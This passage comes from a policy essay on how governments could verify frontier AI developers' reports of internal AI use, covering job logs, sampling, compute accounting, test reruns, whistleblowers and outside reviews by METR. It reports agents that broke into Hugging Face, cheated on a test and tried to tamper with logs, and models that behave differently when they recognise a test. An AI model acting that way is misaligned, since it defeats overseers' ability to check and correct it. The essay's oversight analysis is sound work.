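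The choice between public and confidential reports is harder. The states' internal-use summaries are confidential, as would be most of the federal filings that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes. Such reports would help governments watch for a secret acceleration but would not give the public the information that the forecasters ask for in their joint statement. Ball and Kokotajlo warned against a situation in which only AI companies and perhaps a few senior officials knew about a very powerful system. Toner and colleagues suggest giving the government detailed information and the public more general information. Under that approach, a company could publish its capability trends without revealing how it divides its compute.

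The two sides agree least about what a government should do after an alarming report, such as one showing that a developer's speedup had risen from twofold to sixfold within a year. Since the joint statement, the AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China regulate frontier AI jointly. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences for powerful AI and bans on openly available models, which they think would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They would rather make AI widely available for defence, though they accept that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They also want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI's trajectory changes, but the joint statement does not specify what evidence would justify a change.

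A report about AI systems' permissions would be easier to act on. Both sides think current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as data centres and tech companies. Kokotajlo's group thinks this might change once developers can rigorously show that a system is safe, but says developers are not close to doing so. If a company reported that an AI system was dividing up its compute without human approval, both sides should want people to take back control. The group did not ask companies to list what their internal AI systems are allowed to do, but the two sides may find it easiest to act together on that information.

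## How a developer's report could be checked

A list of what AI systems may do inside a company helps officials only if it is accurate. The developer writes the list, keeps the supporting records and decides what to count. The state offices that receive summaries of internal risk have no express power to see the underlying evidence, and Illinois will not require outside audits until 2028. Officials would need their own ways to check a report, and some claims are much easier to check than others.

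### Which claims leave a record

When a researcher or an AI agent starts an experiment, a scheduling program assigns it to a group of chips and logs the account that started it, the time and the number of chips. Other systems log who changed a piece of code, who approved the change and which accounts can open which files. Developers need these logs to run their business, so most already exist before anyone drafts a report. An outsider can use them to check the reported compute use and list of systems running internally.

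The share of research done by AI is harder to check. Logs show that an agent wrote and ran an experiment, but often not whether a person had the idea or how carefully anyone read the result. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems log their own work in detail, so the human contribution is likely to be less well documented.

A research speedup is the hardest claim to check because there are no records of how fast the company would have gone without AI. An outsider can check the data and arithmetic behind an estimate and see how it changes under other assumptions, but cannot confirm that it is correct.

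| What the developer reports | What an outsider can compare it with | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| List of systems running internally | Job logs, access permissions | Whether a system used for minor tasks belongs on the list |
| Compute use | Job logs, chip counts, cloud bills, electricity use | Which jobs count as research |
| Internal capability level | A repeat of the company's tests | Whether the tests resemble real research |
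| Share of research done by AI | Job and code records, interviews | How much human involvement stops a job from being autonomous |
| Research speedup | The data and calculations behind the estimate | How fast the company would have gone without AI |

### Following a job through the records

Suppose an agent started an experiment at 2 a.m. The job log shows the agent's account and the 64 chips the experiment used. The code history shows that the agent wrote 2,000 lines for the experiment, and the approval record shows that an engineer approved them eight seconds after the agent submitted them. The company could truthfully report that a person had approved the work, but an examiner who compared the three records would see that the engineer could not have read the code before approving it.

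Inspecting records this way can reveal missing approvals, unlisted systems and permissions wider than those the company reported. It misses work on computers outside the logging system and instructions that a person gave in conversation.

The check also relies on nobody having altered the logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents that were trying to cheat on a test also tried to tamper with logs. A company could reduce this risk by sending a copy of each log to storage that neither its agents nor its researchers can change, and letting examiners work from the copy.

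### Drawing a random sample

A large developer runs too many jobs for examiners to read the records of each one, but they can read a random sample. Suppose a developer reports that 30% of its research jobs last quarter were autonomous. An examiner takes the full list of jobs, has a computer pick 400 at random, and reads their records. If the report is right, she should find about 120 autonomous jobs, but she finds 180, or 45%.

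The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 400) ≈ 0.05

so the true share is probably between 40% and 50%. If it were really 30%, the chance of drawing 180 or more autonomous jobs would be less than one in a billion. The report fails the check.

A sample of 400 jobs would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, whether the company ran 20,000 jobs or ten million. At half an hour per job, checking the sample would take 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's work. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would require a sample of 1,600 jobs.

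The examiner also has to choose a sample that suits the figure she is checking. ARI wants developers to report the autonomous share of compute, and a few jobs can use most of the compute. If ten jobs out of 1,000 used 90% of it, a random sample of 400 would include only about four of them. She would do better to inspect every very large job and sample the rest.

Sampling is much less reliable for finding rare events. If the examiner found no unauthorised changes to training code in 400 jobs, up to about 0.75% of all jobs could still contain one. For a company that ran a million jobs, that would be up to 7,500 jobs.

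### How a definition can explain the gap

The developer in the example may not have lied. Suppose the 400 jobs look like this:

| What the records show | Jobs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No person was involved between the request and the use of the result | 120 | 30% |
| No person stepped in while the job ran, but someone reviewed the result before anyone used it | 60 | 15% |
| A person stepped in while the job ran | 220 | 55% |

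The developer reported 30% of jobs as autonomous, counting only those whose results nobody reviewed. The examiner got 45% because she used a newer definition, which counts a job as autonomous if nobody steps in while it runs. Both counted correctly, and the difference comes entirely from 60 jobs that ran without intervention but were reviewed by a person at the end.

The examiner can tell a changed definition from a false report by applying both definitions to the same 400 jobs. If she gets 30% under the developer's definition, the reported figure was accurate, and the dispute is about which definition the law requires. If she still gets 45%, the developer has to find another explanation. A developer could invent a convenient definition after failing a check, so the regulator should have each developer file its definition before the quarter begins, along with a label for every job.

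Some jobs are hard to classify even under a fixed definition. Two examiners could classify the same 400 jobs separately. If they disagreed about 40 of them, differences in judgment could change the figure by up to ten percentage points, twice the sampling margin of error. A regulator that published only that margin would make the figure look more precise than it was.

### Jobs missing from the list

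A sample can't reveal jobs that the company left off the list, so an examiner also has to check the company's total computing use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this compute accounting, which means tracking all of a company's computing power to confirm that the company used it as described and had no undisclosed large training runs or other uses.

A developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips has 216 million chip-hours available over a 90-day quarter. If its logged jobs add up to 190 million and it can show that chips stood idle or under repair for another 10 million, 16 million chip-hours remain unexplained. That is only 7% of the total, but at 35% of the chips' top speed it would provide about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model to twice the EU's threshold.

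The examiner can then compare the developer's totals with evidence from other businesses. Cloud companies have rental records, chip makers have sales records, and the developer's accounts show what it paid both. Electricity use gives a rough check on how busy the chips were, since 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts at full power, not counting cooling and other equipment. If the developer's logs showed its chips mostly idle while its data centre drew close to full power, the logs would be incomplete.

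None of these sources shows whether the chips were used for research or for work for customers. They are also less independent for a company like Google, which designs many of its own chips and owns its data centres. Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting technically difficult, and expect auditors in less thorough audits to take a company's claims about compute on trust. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI and industry to set up a verification technology consortium that would coordinate building a fully verifiable data centre.

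### Repeating the company's tests

Outsiders can check a claim about capability by rerunning the developer's tests. If a developer reports that its best internal model scores 60% on a set of research tasks, an examiner needs access to that model, the same tools and enough compute to repeat the tasks. Rerunning the tests can reveal mistakes and show whether the developer reported only its most favourable results. The examiner also has to confirm that she is testing the model that staff use, including any version without the public safeguards.

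Government testers have already found weaknesses that companies missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI non-public versions of the filters that block harmful requests. The testers found ways past the filters, and the companies used the results to strengthen them.

If a model recognises a test and behaves differently in it, repeating the test will reproduce the error, and an outsider could wrongly confirm that the model is weak or well behaved. Records of the model's ordinary work provide a second source of evidence. If a model fails four-hour tasks in tests but regularly completes similar ones for staff, the test score is too low. Test recognition is a serious problem for reports on capability and safety but has little effect on counts of jobs or chip-hours.

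Repeating a speedup estimate is less conclusive. An examiner could recalculate it from the company's data, as METR did when it got 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The examiner could also ask the company to randomly assign which tasks staff do with AI, but this would measure the time saved on tasks, not the company's overall progress. The most useful rule would probably require developers to choose their method before they see the results and to hand over their data, so that an outsider could check how much the estimate depends on their choices.

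### Interviews and whistleblowers

Staff can explain things missing from the logs. An examiner might ask ten researchers to describe how they approved their last experiment and compare their answers with the approval records. If the company's policy requires a full review and most of the researchers say they skim, she has found a gap between policy and practice that the records alone might not show. The company should not choose whom she interviews, and managers should not be in the room.

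Interviews work poorly when employees fear for their jobs. ARI proposes protecting whistleblowers by law and letting their reports trigger a special examination. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law, but only those whose work involves managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who noticed that the company had left workloads out of its compute figures might not qualify.

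Whistleblower protection should cover anyone who prepares, or has good reason to doubt, the figures in a report. Brundage and colleagues also suggest rewards for people who disclose compute that a company has hidden. Whistleblowers are one of the few ways to learn about a system that appears in no record, but officials can't count on them, because few people may know about the system and a tip may come long after the company started using it.

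### Standing examiners

A company can prepare for an examiner who visits once a year. ARI proposes standing examiners, modelled on bank supervisors, who would work alongside other government staff who test the models. ARI argues that each group would catch problems the other misses. Testers might find that a model had crossed a danger threshold and the company had done nothing, while examiners might find that the company had never run the tests it promised.

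A permanent team could also ask about changes as they happened. If a developer gave its agents permission to start training runs in the second week of a quarter, the team could ask for the reason that week, months before the regulator received a filing.

The banking precedent also shows the limits of supervision. Federal Reserve supervisors identified problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in March 2023, but the Fed's review found that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Examiners who work beside the same people for years may become reluctant to criticise them, or hope to be hired by them. ARI would rotate the teams and restrict job moves between the examination teams and developers.

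### Penalties for false statements

Penalties make companies more careful about what they report, although they do not find errors. How much more careful depends on the chance of getting caught. If a company expects a one in ten chance of detection and a fine of $1 million, a false report costs it $100,000 on average, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. Better checks, larger fines and requiring an executive to sign the report personally all raise that cost.

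When terms are vague, it is hard to prove that a company knew its statement was false. The developer that reported 30% could defend itself by pointing to its definition, which is another reason to set definitions in advance. A company might also refuse to hand over records. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as is standard in financial auditing.

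### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models, starting with the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). These reviews are the closest precedents for an outside check on a report about internal use. When METR (2026) reviewed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, it saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and received answers from Anthropic to more than two dozen questions.

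An outside reviewer can find problems in the evidence behind a developer's report. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and it said that none of them believed the model met its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five of the 16 had at first given answers that implied more risk. Anthropic had contacted those five, and said that these employees had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question.

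The survey's wording was a bigger problem than the miscounted answer. The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 49% would have given the same answer. METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it.

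METR saw the survey questions, an internal review and some of Anthropic's data on whether its progress was accelerating. It saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with the five employees. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to support it. It was persuaded largely by its own tests and by months of public use that had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. If a company used a model only internally, there would be no such public record.

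The review was also slow. METR began on 6 March and published on 8 May, nine weeks later. By then Anthropic had announced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR had a different kind of access when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to try to form an independent view of what the agents had done. They published their findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended.

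OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July. Both versions of the report state that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Such a statement is an easy and useful safeguard because readers learn whether the missing parts matter.

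Critics thought OpenAI's terms were too restrictive for a truly independent investigation. The Decoder reports that METR has since said a thorough investigation would need to let investigators run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Three people can reconstruct an episode in six days, but they probably can't find out why the models behaved that way or whether other incidents went unnoticed.

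### The promise of embedded evaluators

The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed in September 2026 to having outside evaluators embedded in the company, and that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators would work inside a company over a longer period, so they could notice changes that a review of finished documents would miss. They would resemble ARI's standing examiners in this respect, but would not have a regulator's legal powers.

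METR's eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data come closest to this so far. That access must have begun by about 20 August, before the September promise, so it is not clear evidence that Anthropic has kept the promise. As of early December, neither company appears to have announced who its embedded evaluators are, what they can see, or whether the company can edit their findings.

The last of these matters most to a government, given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment. An embedded evaluator with the right to send CAISI an unredacted version would solve the problem of redactions.

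### Four levels of assurance

The METR reviews differ so much in access that a reader learns little from the phrase "independently checked". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the differences clear. The levels are meant for safety and security audits in general, so the example conclusions in this table adapt them to a report on internal AI use.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What auditors can see | What they might conclude | What they could miss |
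|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Test access to models, some internal documents, a few interviews | "The report does not conflict with the documents we saw" | Differences between the documents and actual practice |
| 2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Samples of logs, compute records, interviews across teams | "Our sample supports the reported 30%" | Hidden systems or training runs |
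| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and relevant records, with continuous monitoring | "Compute records show no undisclosed run above the agreed size" | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | "The report is accurate even if the company tried to deceive us" | Completely new methods of deception |

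Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates highly uncertain. In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already achievable, level 2 would be possible by the middle of the year, and level 3 might be possible by early 2027 if significant investment began soon. They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Level 2 would be enough to check the share of research done by AI, because that check depends on samples. Establishing that a company has no unreported systems requires the compute accounting of level 3. METR's spring review of the risk report looks closest to level 1, since it relied mainly on material that Anthropic supplied.

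An accurate audit of one system can also mislead about the company. Developers usually run several versions of a model, and an auditor who examined only the public one might miss an internal version with far wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company and to treat their conclusions as expired when something important changes. For example, an auditor might certify a list of permissions on 1 March on the condition that no agent can start a large training run alone. If the company lifted that restriction on 10 March, the certificate would lapse until the auditor checked again.

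### Protecting secrets

An examiner with full access to a developer's confidential information could leak any of it. Companies already face this problem in mergers and handle it by letting a small team study a rival's records while keeping that team out of decisions that could exploit them. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and letting each auditor see only part of the information.

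Software could reduce what auditors need to see. OpenMined, which develops privacy tools, has tested a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that lets each side in an evaluation keep its material hidden from the other. So far they have used it only on small systems that are not in commercial use. To check autonomous jobs, an examiner could start with job logs that leave out the code and results, and ask for the details only in doubtful cases.

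These measures would reduce the risk but not remove it. Collecting less information makes sense when a simpler check is enough. But the danger of leaks is a weak argument for ruling out outside checks altogether, because companies already let financial auditors and security testers see sensitive material under strict terms.

### Finding enough examiners

Sampling needs few people. At 200 hours per developer, checking five developers would take 1,000 hours a quarter, or about two full-time examiners. Money is not the main obstacle either. Five audits at level 2 would cost roughly $5 million, a small part of the $84 million a year the Institute for Progress wants for CAISI.

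Too few people can judge whether an experiment was really autonomous, or notice when a company's explanation makes no sense. Many of those who can work for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with shares in a company from leading its audit, but let such people do narrow technical work if they disclose their holdings. ARI thinks the government can build enough expertise but probably not enough capacity to examine every developer continuously. It proposes that the government later bring in accredited private verifiers, but always do some examinations itself so that its staff keep their skills.

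### Auditors who depend on the companies

An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on its client. METR avoids the most direct form of this problem because, according to its *Featured Research* page, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models and free use of them. But it still needs their permission for the next review, which may matter as much as money to a research organisation.

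Financial regulators often doubt an auditor's independence when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose only clients were five frontier developers would get an average of 20% of its fees from each, so it would need other work to stay under either limit. ARI proposes that developers pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would then pay the verifiers. It would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from any one developer, and adjust the cap to the size of the market.

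In ARI's final phase, each developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. If the developer's verifier reported that 30% of jobs were autonomous and the government's reported 45%, officials would know that at least one had made a mistake or that the two had used different definitions, and could send their own examiners to read the disputed jobs.
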